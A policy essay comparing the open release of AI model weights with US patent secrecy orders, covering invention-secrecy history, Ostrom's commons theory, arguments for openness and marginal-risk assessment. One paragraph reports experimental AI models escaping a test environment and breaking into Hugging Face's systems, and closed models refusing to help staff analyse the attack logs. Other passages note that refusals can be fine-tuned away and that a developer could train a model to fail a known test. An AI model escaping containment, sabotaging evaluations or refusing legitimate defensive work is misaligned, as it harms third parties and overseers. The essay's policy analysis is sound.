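# Reconciling open release of AI models with limits on hazardous capabilities: lessons from patent secrecy

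## Open model weights, the patent bargain and secrecy orders

Developers of open-weight AI models let anyone download the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Some people argue that developers should publish weights because the weights belong, in some sense, to everyone. Others want developers to withhold any model with a hazardous capability, meaning one that would materially help a person cause grave harm, such as building a biological weapon or mounting a major cyberattack. Patent law has a similar, older conflict. Inventors who want a patent must publish how their inventions work, but in 1917 Congress gave the US government the power to keep some inventions secret, and officials still use a version of that power.

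### Weights and what it means to publish them

A language model turns text into more text through a very long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers used in those calculations. During training, a program adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs get better. For a leading model, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. The finished weights are stored as a set of files. Anyone with those files and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's help. They can also change it, most often by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples.

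Most people use hosted models. The developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers this gives a host, including monitoring use, limiting it, cutting off an abusive customer, updating the safeguards and shutting the model down. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses these powers over that copy.

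People often call any downloadable model "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. It requires developers to provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Users must also be free to use the system for any purpose. Meta's Llama models don't qualify because Meta withholds the training code and attaches restrictive licence terms. An open-weight release requires much less. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count a model as openly released if its weights are available for download, even if nothing else is. The typical open-weight developer therefore releases a trained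 model but withholds most of the information needed to reproduce it.

Publication is permanent because files are easy to copy. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters many casual misusers, but a motivated person can still get it from someone who saved it or uploaded it elsewhere. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse the release. Three of the eight contributors to their framework work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases large open models, so opponents of openness are not the only ones who make this point. It is about as widely accepted as any point in this debate, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also make it.

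The permanence of a weight release matters more because the safeguards can be removed. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away and share the altered copy. If a developer later finds a flaw, it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. However, the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run or fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the added misuse risk from frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

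### The patent bargain

A patent gives an inventor a temporary exclusive right to an invention. US patents now generally last twenty years from filing; until the 1990s they lasted seventeen years from grant. In exchange for this right, the inventor publishes how the invention works, and everyone may use it freely once the patent expires. Courts call this exchange the patent bargain. In *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether a drug company had disclosed enough to meet its side of the bargain.

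In exchange for a patent, the inventor must describe the invention in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms" under section 112 of the patent statute, so that a person skilled in the field can make and use it. Patent lawyers call this requirement enablement. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) explains in *Enablement of Chemical/Biotechnical Applications* that disclosure alone is not enough, because the public must be able to use the invention when the patent ends.

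Amgen had claimed every antibody that binds to one particular spot and works in the same way, a class with potentially millions of members. Its patents described 26 of them, according to SCOTUSblog. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough to teach a skilled reader to make and use the whole class. But according to a summary on JD Supra, the justices accepted that a patent may require the reader to do a reasonable amount of adapting and testing.

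Under this rule, the inventor of something dangerous cannot protect the public by being vague about the crucial step, because a patent without that step is invalid. A valid patent is a working set of instructions that people in any country can read.

*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a study of invention secrecy by the House Committee on Government Operations, includes an example from the US Navy. During the Second World War the Navy coated its ships with a copper-based paint, HP-15, that let them stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. Before that they had docked about every six months. The Navy's patent counsel testified in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to analyse and make it within any reasonable time. But he said a patent application for the paint was "a book which tells the complete story" and deserved a secrecy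 order.

### From wartime measure to permanent law

A government secrecy order forbids disclosure of an invention in a patent application and holds back the patent. Congress created the power to issue these orders on 6 October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. The Commissioner of Patents could order secrecy if publication "might assist the enemy or endanger the successful prosecution of the war", among other grounds, and could withhold the patent until the war ended. The power came from a patent statute, not from the Espionage Act of the same year, as some later accounts claim. The statute's full title in the Monthly Catalog of US government publications also includes the aims of stimulating invention and protecting patent owners.

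On 1 July 1940, while the United States was still neutral, Congress allowed the patent commissioner to withhold patents in peacetime for as long as he thought the national interest required. At his request, the War and Navy Departments set up a joint board that August to advise him. According to an unsigned paper of February 1941 in the board's files, an inventor could get round the law by filing abroad, sending a description abroad, or publishing at home before an order arrived. Congress closed part of the gap in August 1941. Inventors now needed a licence to apply for a patent in another country, and anyone who knowingly broke a secrecy order faced a $10,000 fine, two years in prison, or both. The rules still allowed inventors to publish at home before an order arrived.

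In 1942 Congress extended the power for the rest of the war. The advisory board's policy was to impose an order whenever there was doubt. The number of orders in force rose from 727 in mid-December 1941 to 8,293 at the end of 1944. *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that orders covered some 11,200 applications over the whole war. Officials lifted most of the orders in 1945.

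The temporary wartime secrecy laws were due to lapse once a peace treaty with Japan took effect. Before that happened, the United States was fighting in Korea, and President Truman had proclaimed a national emergency in December 1950. The Defense Department had repeatedly asked for new authority, and Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which became law on 1 February 1952. The act has no expiry date. In peacetime an order lasts for one year, and the agency behind it can have it renewed a year at a time. During a declared emergency, an order stayed in force without review until six months after the emergency ended.

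In practice, that temporary exception was the rule for 27 years. Truman's emergency remained in force until the National Emergencies Act of 1976 terminated it, with a two-year delay, so the orders continued until March 1979. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded in 1980 that Congress had never set out a rationale for invention secrecy in peacetime. The committee had an obvious interest in reform, but its account of the dates is hard to dispute.

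Other countries have similar powers. Section 22 of Britain's Patents Act 1977 lets the head of the patent office prohibit or restrict publication of information in an application if it might harm national security or public safety. Allies have also kept inventions secret together. In July 1943 the American and British Combined Chiefs of Staff agreed to stop the release of all public information about radar in the United States and the British Commonwealth. In 1980 the American patent office was holding two applications, one of which came from Britain, that were so sensitive that not even its security-cleared examiners could read them.

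### What an order does to an inventor

The current statute, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, provides two routes to a secrecy order. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the commissioner issues an order when the agency concerned advises that publication might be detrimental to national security. If the government has no such interest, the commissioner picks out applications that look risky and shows them to the defence agencies. If an agency head thinks that publication would be detrimental, they notify the commissioner, who then has to issue the order. Orders of this second kind are private-inventor orders, listed as "John Doe" orders in the official statistics.

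Once the order arrives, the inventor may not publish or disclose the invention, or file for a patent on it abroad without permission. Examiners normally continue with the application until it is ready for a patent and then stop, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025). Wilful disclosure is a crime, and the 1951 act kept the 1941 maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office may also treat the invention as abandoned, and the inventor then forfeits every claim against the government based on it. The office's position in 1980 was that dropping the application does not end the order, which covers the application's subject matter and stays in force until the office revokes it.

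The USPTO has three types of secrecy order, which vary in strictness. The mildest allows filing in certain countries and wide use of the technical data, as long as nobody exports it unlawfully. Inventors can sometimes still make money while under an order. In December 1943, an official at the Petroleum Administration for War noticed that many owners of secret applications were licensing their inventions and presumably collecting royalties. Because the patent term had not started to run, secrecy was in effect lengthening their monopoly.

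Classification is a separate system from secrecy orders, though the two overlap. Under classification, the state marks information as secret and limits access to cleared people. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, produced, had someone produce for it, or controls. They must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do, and must set a date or event for release, usually no more than 25 years away. These rules don't cover an engineer who invents something alone, but a secrecy order can. The test for a secrecy order is also vaguer, requiring only an agency head's opinion that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security".

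Most secrecy orders have covered work that was already classified. Of the 243 orders that the patent office issued in 1979, 200 covered applications that arrived with classification markings. But an order can remain in force after the work itself is declassified. Conductron, a Michigan company, made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft, and both the tiles and the patent application were secret. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because the technology had advanced, but the secrecy order on the application lasted until February 1975.

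### A description and a working product

Patent law and the open-weight movement both treat disclosure as the default. Even a risk-management framework by Tse and colleagues begins with the benefits of open release, including outside scrutiny of models and a wider spread of power. Both make an exception for danger, although its scope is still disputed for AI. Neither forces anyone to publish, so an inventor can keep a trade secret and a developer can keep a model on its own servers. An inventor who publishes gets an exclusive right in return, while a developer who releases weights gets nothing comparable.

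Publication is hard to undo for both patents and model weights. During World War II, the Patent Office tried "impounding" patents it had already issued, which meant taking copies off sale and closing its files to readers. A list from September 1945 has six of them. Impounding a patent was much like removing a model from Hugging Face, and neither does anything about the copies people already have.

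The main difference between a patent and open model weights is that the weights are ready to use. A person who reads a patent on a radar absorber still has to find the materials, equipment and skill to make one, and may make it badly. Anyone can copy weights at almost no cost, so it hardly matters that they come without instructions for building the model. Running the largest models does cost money, but it is much easier than building one. Other things being equal, mistakenly releasing weights is therefore worse than mistakenly publishing a patent.

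Patent officials also have an advantage that AI regulators may lack, because an inventor who wants a patent must submit the invention to a government office, which keeps the application confidential until publication. A developer can upload model weights without asking anyone, unless a rule requires a review first.

Some of the differences favour openness, though. Outsiders can learn fairly little from weights alone about how to train the next model, and weights submitted as a patent application would fail the enablement test. Withholding weights also keeps back more than a secrecy order does, since an order covers one invention. A general-purpose model's weights contain the hazardous capability along with translation, coding help and everything else the model can do, so a developer who withholds them withholds all of it from people who wanted to run the model themselves.

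## Establish what the demand for openness requires

People want developers to publish weights to meet several needs, some of which can be met in other ways. A researcher who wants to check a model for flaws may only need a way to study it. A hospital that fears a foreign supplier will cut it off needs a copy on its own machines. Anyone who designs or judges a restriction on release has to know which of these needs it would leave unmet.

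### The July 2026 letter

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Reports followed that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models.

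On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter defending open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the group. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both mostly offer closed models. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter had more than 270 signatories, not including Anthropic.

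The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, preserve competition, and keep customers from depending on a single provider. They also think openness makes AI safer, because more people can find and fix flaws and because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that altered versions are hard to trace.

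They address all their requests to policymakers, asking for computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models". They don't ask any company to publish a particular model, so OpenAI and Google could sign without releasing anything. Some signatories also have an obvious commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computing power.

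### What developers owe for shared work

The letter leaves out the moral argument that models belong to everyone. According to that argument, developers owe something back because they train models on text, pictures and code that millions of people made.

An older version of this complaint concerns knowledge in general. In *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (2003), the librarian Charlotte Hess and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described how digital technology let companies "extract value from resources previously held in common" and then claim property rights in them. They compared this to enclosure, the fencing-off of shared farmland in England and elsewhere in Europe.

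Even if developers owe a debt, it isn't obvious that they should settle it by publishing model weights. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that copyright holders want notice, fair payment and credit when someone uses their work. Publishing the weights gives a novelist none of these. It may even make payment less likely, since a developer that gives its model away has less revenue to share. Developers could settle a debt to the public with free weights, but they could also do so through cheap access or a tax on profits. A biological attack would also endanger the people who wrote the training data, so they have an interest in safety as well as in access.

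### What Ostrom meant by a commons

People who say that models belong to everyone often call them a commons. Lawyers and activists use that word loosely, but Ostrom gave it a fairly exact meaning. She won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how people govern shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems.

Her work was partly a response to the biologist Garrett Hardin, who argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will inevitably ruin it unless a government or a private owner takes over. Hess and Ostrom objected that Hardin had described a pasture "open to all", which is not a commons. Nobody has the legal right to exclude anyone under open access, whereas under common property a defined group holds a bundle of rights, including the right to exclude everyone else. By this definition a modern corporation is also common property, so a commons can be quite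 exclusive.

Ostrom and her colleagues collected case studies of shared resources, and she looked for the rules that successful groups had in common. The team recorded 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do, but no specific rule reliably went with success. She then looked for broader regularities, which she called design principles. The version in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), has eight:

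- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most of the people affected by the rules can take part in making and changing them.
- The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start very low and get stronger if someone keeps breaking the rules.
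- Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
- If the resource is part of a larger system, several layers of organisation govern it together.

In 2009 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies that had tested these principles. In two-thirds of the studies, lasting systems had most of the principles and failed systems did not. This is good evidence about water and timber, although it is a correlation. Ostrom thought "best practices" might have been a better name for the principles.

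Laboratory experiments support the principle that users should help make the rules. Ostrom and two colleagues gave groups of eight people tokens to divide between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared pool whose return depended on how much everyone put in. Game theory predicted that selfish players would put a total of 64 tokens into the pool, although they would all earn considerably more if they stopped at 36. Players who couldn't talk did even worse than predicted. Players who could talk often agreed on a limit and kept to it. Groups that could talk and chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the maximum after subtracting the fines.

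Rules imposed from outside worked less well than discussion in a field experiment in Colombia. Researchers let people in five villages discuss how much time to spend harvesting an imaginary forest. In five other villages, they imposed the ideal limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. Villagers under the imposed limit took more than those who could talk. According to Hess and Ostrom, some governments had similar trouble after nationalising real forests that local people had managed. The governments lacked the money and staff to guard the forests, which ended up open to anyone.

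### Whether published weights are a commons

Published weights fail most of Ostrom's tests. Anyone can download them, so there is no boundary between users and non-users. Altered copies spread untracked, so the resource itself has no clear boundary. Nobody can monitor what people do with the model on their own computers. Graduated penalties require someone who can first warn an abuser and later cut them off, but nobody can cut off a person who has already downloaded the weights. A licence can forbid misuse, but it does little to stop someone already planning a crime.

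Hess and Ostrom divide ownership into five rights, which help to show what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. The first two are access to a resource and extraction of its products. Customers of a hosted model have both for as long as the host allows, because they can send it requests and keep the answers. Someone who downloads the weights also gains much of the third right, management, because they can alter the model. The fourth is exclusion, the right to decide who else may use the resource. Nobody can exercise this right after publication, so it doesn't pass to the community. The fifth is the right to sell or lease management and exclusion, which is worth little when nobody can exclude anyone.

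A hosted model comes closer to a commons, because the company hosting it can monitor customers and warn or suspend them before banning them. But the company also writes the rules, and the people affected by them usually have no vote. Neither arrangement is a commons by Ostrom's standards. A closer match would be a group of universities, hospitals and public agencies that held the weights jointly, wrote their own rules and could expel members. Such a group would have to exclude outsiders, and *Open Access and Information Commons* (2020) finds the same requirement in the theory of Ostrom's school as a whole.

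The demand for a say in decisions is therefore hard to reconcile with unrestricted release. A developer that publishes a hazardous model decides for everyone it might harm, and no later vote can reverse that decision. A developer that withholds a model also decides alone, but it or someone else can revisit the decision. To satisfy people who want a say, a developer or a government would have to give them a role in deciding what gets released. The experiments are only a partial guide to how well this would work, because all the players depended on the same pool, whereas someone planning an attack doesn't care about preserving anything.

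### The reply that knowledge is not used up

Supporters of open release can reasonably reply that fishing communities need boundaries because a fish caught by one person is no longer available to anyone else. Weights are different because a million people can copy them without changing the original. Legal scholars who write about information often use "commons" in a sense that fits weights better. Hess and Ostrom quote Lawrence Lessig's description of a commons as something "that we all get to enjoy without the permission of any".

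Ostrom's own classification supports the reply. She sorted goods by how hard it is to exclude people from using them and by how much one person's use reduces the supply for others. Fisheries are common-pool resources because excluding people is hard and each catch reduces the stock. She listed knowledge as a public good because excluding people is hard but use doesn't reduce the supply. Weights on a company's server fit her category of toll goods, which includes theatres, because the company can easily exclude people and one more user takes little from the others. When the company publishes the weights, they become a public good.

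People on several sides accept this description. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps its model weights private, has called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". According to the Atlantic Council, Xi Jinping presented China as a provider of international public goods in AI at a July 2026 conference in Shanghai.

The economic argument for publishing is that if one more copy costs almost nothing, turning away anyone who would benefit from it wastes value. A free hosted service wouldn't fully solve the problem, because each request uses up computing power that somebody has to pay for. With published weights, users can pay for their own computing and adapt the model to their own work.

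A familiar weakness of the argument is that people can enjoy a public good without helping to pay for it. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Simon Hedlin (2026) says some open-weight developers struggle to raise money because investors don't like a business that gives its main product away. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. Patent law deals with the same problem by giving the inventor a temporary monopoly.

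Hazardous models raise a more serious problem, because the harm that the owner of each additional copy does to other people has to be counted along with the expense of copying the files. A company that hosts its model can refuse a customer who looks dangerous, but a company that publishes can't choose its users, so it has to compare the benefit to everyone who might download the model with the expected harm from all of them. The harm from one user who causes a catastrophe could outweigh the benefit to a very large number of ordinary users. Ostrom's examples of public goods include both knowledge and the "peace and security of a community", and publishing a hazardous capability might add to knowledge at the expense of peace and security.

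Ostrom's theory of the commons therefore does not support unrestricted release. The public-good argument strongly supports it for models that can't do much harm, but for other models its support depends on how much harm they would do.

### Power in a few hands

Three providers account for about 88% of US companies' use of language models through APIs, according to an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Hrant Kostanyan cites the estimate in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). He works for Reflection, which develops open models and signed the July letter. He argues that this concentration lets a few firms set prices and terms for everyone else, and that a fault or policy change at one of them would affect every business that depends on it.

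A choice of suppliers would remedy this, and open weights are well suited to provide it. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can host the model and compete on price, and a customer who dislikes every host can run it privately. Giving researchers access to study the model wouldn't help such a customer. Neither would a share of the profits, because the same few firms would still make the decisions.

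However, open weights do not redistribute other kinds of power. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the world's computing capacity, and a small company with a free copy of a huge model still has to rent machines from someone else. Amodei adds that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret for its own army and police. Publishing other models would not deprive the government of that model, though it might help others keep up.

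### A supply that nobody can switch off

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to an AI model for the first time. The order covered Anthropic's Fable 5, and the Commerce Department later reversed it. The day after the order, according to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as something any business could run on its own hardware. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Axios reported in *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that Saif Khan, speaking on a CNAS panel, predicted that much of the world would now lean towards Chinese open models over the leading American ones.

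A country with this worry needs the actual weights, because a foreign government can override a promise of reliable access. A ministry or a national laboratory could hold a copy under contract and run it for the country's hospitals and banks, so the weights don't have to be public. Public release would still be better for countries that no supplier or government is willing to favour, because they wouldn't need permission to get the weights.

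Having a copy is not enough for independence, though. Chinmayi Sharma argued in Lawfare in September 2026 that free weights can give foreign companies a way into a country's market, because the weights are useless without the surrounding infrastructure, which the same companies may supply. The Tony Blair Institute argues that when middle-sized powers build their own open models from scratch, those models soon fall behind the best ones and become obsolete.

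Countries that want control over their own AI also need developers elsewhere to keep publishing open models. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover the overseas deployment of some models but exempt access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS responded with *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which discusses what the change might mean for these countries. Copies already downloaded would keep working, but a country could still lose access to the next model's weights, and the exemption would leave it with the rented access it was trying to avoid.

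### Flaws that outsiders can find

The argument from scrutiny comes from computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military system should still be safe if the enemy steals it. Security researchers have since come to distrust "security by obscurity", or relying on secrecy about how a system works. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make an attacker's job harder, but they object that it gives the designers false confidence and keeps out the people who would have found the faults.

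Kostanyan fairly complains that closed AI companies design their own safety tests, grade their own work and publish the results, while most outsiders can't repeat the tests. A company that relies on keeping its weights secret also fails Kerckhoffs's test, because somebody might steal them. The July signatories make the same point when they say closed models "can be breached".

But Hall and colleagues say that these security principles don't require anyone to disclose every detail. When researchers find a flaw in a program, good practice is usually to tell the developer privately and publish once there has been time for a fix. Hall and colleagues also cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. The second condition is hard to meet with open weights, because the developer can't make people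 replace the old version, and the published flaw still works on it.

The access needed to satisfy this claim depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know whether a model gives dangerous answers can often test it with prompts. Studying its internal workings requires the weights, and tracing a fault to its source may also require the training data. Hall and colleagues report little agreement among experts about which kinds of access are necessary or sufficient. Still, access for independent researchers could meet most of this need without giving the weights to everyone. The developer shouldn't be able to choose only friendly researchers or stop researchers from publishing.

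### What a partial release can meet

A partial release is anything short of publishing the full weights, such as a hosted model, access for study, or copies for approved organisations. It can fully meet some of these claims but barely meet others.

| Claim | What would satisfy it | Could a partial release do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers owe something for shared work | Payment, credit or cheap use | Yes. Publishing weights doesn't pay anyone. |
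| Turning people away wastes value | Use at the cost of computing, and freedom to adapt the model | In part. People who need to alter the model or run it privately may lose out. |
| Affected people should help set the rules | A real role in release decisions | Yes, if the developer or the state shares the decision. |
| A few firms and states have too much power | Capable models that rivals can run and change | Poorly. Whoever approves the holders also chooses the competitors. |
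| Outsiders need to find flaws | Study access, sometimes including weights, data and methods | Mostly, if researchers are independent. |
| Countries need a supply that nobody can switch off | A copy on their own hardware, and people to run it | A hosted model can't. A copy held by a public body can. |

The claim about concentrated power is the hardest to meet without publication. But a company that wants to compete with the largest providers mostly needs a model that writes, translates and programs well, and rarely needs one that can help design a virus. If developers could reliably leave out the hazardous capability, the models they released could still meet most of the demand for competition. Cybersecurity is harder, because finding a weakness takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or to attack it.

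### Whether broad access helps defenders more

Amodei answered the July letter within days. He denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open models, and said banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He proposed keeping powerful chips from China, stopping companies from copying rival models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed.

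He rejected the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas a defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence of how long a defence takes.

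The best case for the other side is an incident from the same month. Experimental OpenAI models with hacking abilities escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. When the site's staff tried to reconstruct the attack, leading closed models refused to read the logs because the work looked like hacking, so the staff used GLM-5.2 instead. Kostanyan uses the incident to argue that restrictions hinder defenders while attackers get around them.

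It is a strong example, but it shows that defenders need capable models, not that everyone does. A closed provider could have solved the problem by switching off the refusals for Hugging Face's staff, if it could have verified their identities quickly enough. A model already on your own machine needs nobody's approval, which saves time in an emergency. But the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026, in a figure Hedlin cites, that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Defenders who can get the closed models therefore have some time to repair their systems before everyone has the same ability.

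The two sides may both be right about their own examples. A software company can sometimes write and distribute a fix within days, while a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing before reaching billions of people. The signatories' main precedent, open-source software, is much closer to the first case. The signatories were also more cautious than Amodei suggested. They wrote that openness "may be" an important path to safety, but did not claim that it necessarily helps defenders more.

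Neither side offered measurements of the balance. Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle the question, and *Beyond the Binary* would also let demonstrated safety determine how open a model should be. Kostanyan wants to judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. Testing can show how much a model would help an attacker, but it shows less directly how much the model would help defenders, because that also depends on how fast they can deploy a remedy.

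## Decide whether a capability is hazardous enough to withhold

Almost any capable model could help somebody do harm, so a restriction needs a standard that separates serious hazards from ordinary ones. Under US patent law, the standard is whether publication might damage national security. Most people who assess AI models instead use marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do.

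### The legal standard for secrecy

The statute behind US secrecy orders, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, sets a stricter test for withholding private inventions than for withholding those the government partly or wholly owns. A defence agency must conclude that publishing a private invention "would" be detrimental to national security, but if the government has an ownership stake, an agency need only think that publication "might" be. The statute doesn't define either word, set a minimum amount of harm, or tell officials to consider what the public loses or whether an enemy already knows the same thing.

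In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations called this standard "subjective and absolute". It preferred the test then used for classified documents, which required that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage. Under that test, an official can at least be asked to show why the expectation of damage is reasonable.

Reviewers in the Second World War had even less guidance. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that their standard "was not explicit", but one reviewer at the War Production Board said he considered whether an invention had a direct bearing on the war effort and whether the enemy could use the information in the application.

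Those two tests work fairly well for a patent application, which covers one invention. They would let through a better hairbrush and stop a new radar. They would be useless for general-purpose AI models. An army can use translation and programming help just as a business can, so every good model would fail.

There is some evidence that the wartime reviewers chose sensibly, in that they mostly picked out important inventions. Gross found that later patents cited the secret inventions more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same class and year. But an important invention isn't necessarily dangerous, and citations don't measure danger.

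The lack of a written standard also makes the reviewers' record hard to check. The share of formally evaluated applications that they ordered secret rose from about 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945. Patent examiners may have become better at forwarding only the serious cases, or the reviewers may have become stricter. Gross found no sign in the agencies' papers that the standard had changed, but there is no written rule to compare the decisions with.

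The Navy's treatment of two ship paints shows how much judgements about secrecy could change. Its patent counsel had wanted any patent application on HP-15, its wartime paint, to be kept secret. Years later the Navy developed a paint that could keep hulls free of barnacles for up to five years. It advertised the new paint, obtained three patents and licensed it to 24 companies. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, no agency ever asked for secrecy. There may have been a good reason for the change, such as the end of the war, but the statute gave officials no reason to record one.

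Officials sometimes made early, informal judgements of marginal risk by considering what other people already knew. During the war they could lift an order if the enemy had comparable technology. The Patent Office could also try to talk an agency out of an order by pointing out that somebody had already published the invention.

### The 1971 screening list

Patent staff can't send every application to the Pentagon, so they use a screening list to decide which ones the defence agencies should see. The January 1971 edition was 24 pages long. The Federation of American Scientists (2010), a science policy group, published a copy that the researcher Michael Ravnitzky had obtained.

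Most of the entries concern weapons and military equipment. Nestor's *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* cites chemical warfare agents, self-sealing aircraft fuel tanks and noise devices for psychological warfare, but also inflatable boats and rafts. The list included solar generators more than 20% efficient and other energy conversion systems more than roughly 70–80% efficient. One entry covered any weapons system whose components "would bring about a unique result or results", which excludes very little because an invention must be new to be patented.

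Inventions on the list were only referred for review, so the inventor of a raft didn't automatically receive a secrecy order. A broad list is reasonable at this stage, because an unnecessary referral takes some time, whereas a missed one could lead to the publication of a weapon design. However, a fixed technical threshold can become outdated. The list's threshold of 20 per cent efficiency for solar cells was far above what ordinary cells achieved in 1971, but many rooftop panels now exceed it.

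Outsiders can't tell whether the entry is still there. The government has refused requests for the current list. It released a 2009 edition but blacked out everything below the broad headings, which Nestor found were the same as those of 1971. This secrecy makes errors harder to find, because the engineers who would notice an obsolete entry never see the list. Officials have to find the mistakes themselves, and they don't appear to have looked often. According to a description hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the revisions up to 1984 were three pages in 1978, one in 1979 and one in 1984.

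The secret list is also unfair to inventors. The standard US application form has a box for inventions under a secrecy order and cites a regulation, but the regulation doesn't explain what sort of invention might threaten national security. Somebody with a new raft had no reason to expect a secrecy order. Inventors who don't know what the list covers can't decide sensibly whether to seek a patent, keep a trade secret or work on something else. Even those who would gladly keep a dangerous idea quiet may not realise that it is dangerous.

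Defenders of secrecy usually argue that an adversary could piece together small, harmless-looking facts about what worries the government. Nestor accepts that some entries should stay secret, but points out that Britain released its equivalent list in 2008 with few redactions. In the 1980s the Pentagon compromised on another list, its catalogue of militarily critical technologies. It produced a secret edition of about 500 pages and a public edition of about 100 to tell people which fields were sensitive. Neither example proves that publication did no harm, but both governments evidently thought the risk acceptable.

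An AI regulator could make the same compromise by publishing the types of capability it worries about and how much a model would have to help an attacker to justify withholding it, while keeping the test questions secret. Some of the questions would be dangerous to publish, and a developer that had seen the test could train its model to fail it.

### Marginal risk

In February 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for judging open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Some studies at the time had shown that a chatbot would give out dangerous information, without checking whether a search engine would have given out the same information. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps:

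1. Describe the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Work out how much of this harm people can already do without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

A language model can write convincing fraudulent emails that trick people into handing over their passwords, but criminals could already write them, and email filters and browser warnings stop many of them whoever the author is. Showing that a model can write such an email is therefore only the first step. A study would also have to show that the model gets more emails past the defences, or lets criminals send convincing ones to far more people.

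Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to existing research on seven types of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most of it couldn't establish the marginal risk. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged that open models then added little to the danger of automated searches for software flaws, but that open image models had made it much easier to produce fake sexual pictures of real people, a substantial added harm.

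The method soon influenced policy. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration assessed open models by their marginal risks and benefits, and advised the government to monitor them but not yet to restrict them. The judgement on cyberattacks is now dated. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in 2023 could manage cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with under a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically need more than ten years' experience. The six steps are still usable, but somebody has to repeat them as models improve.

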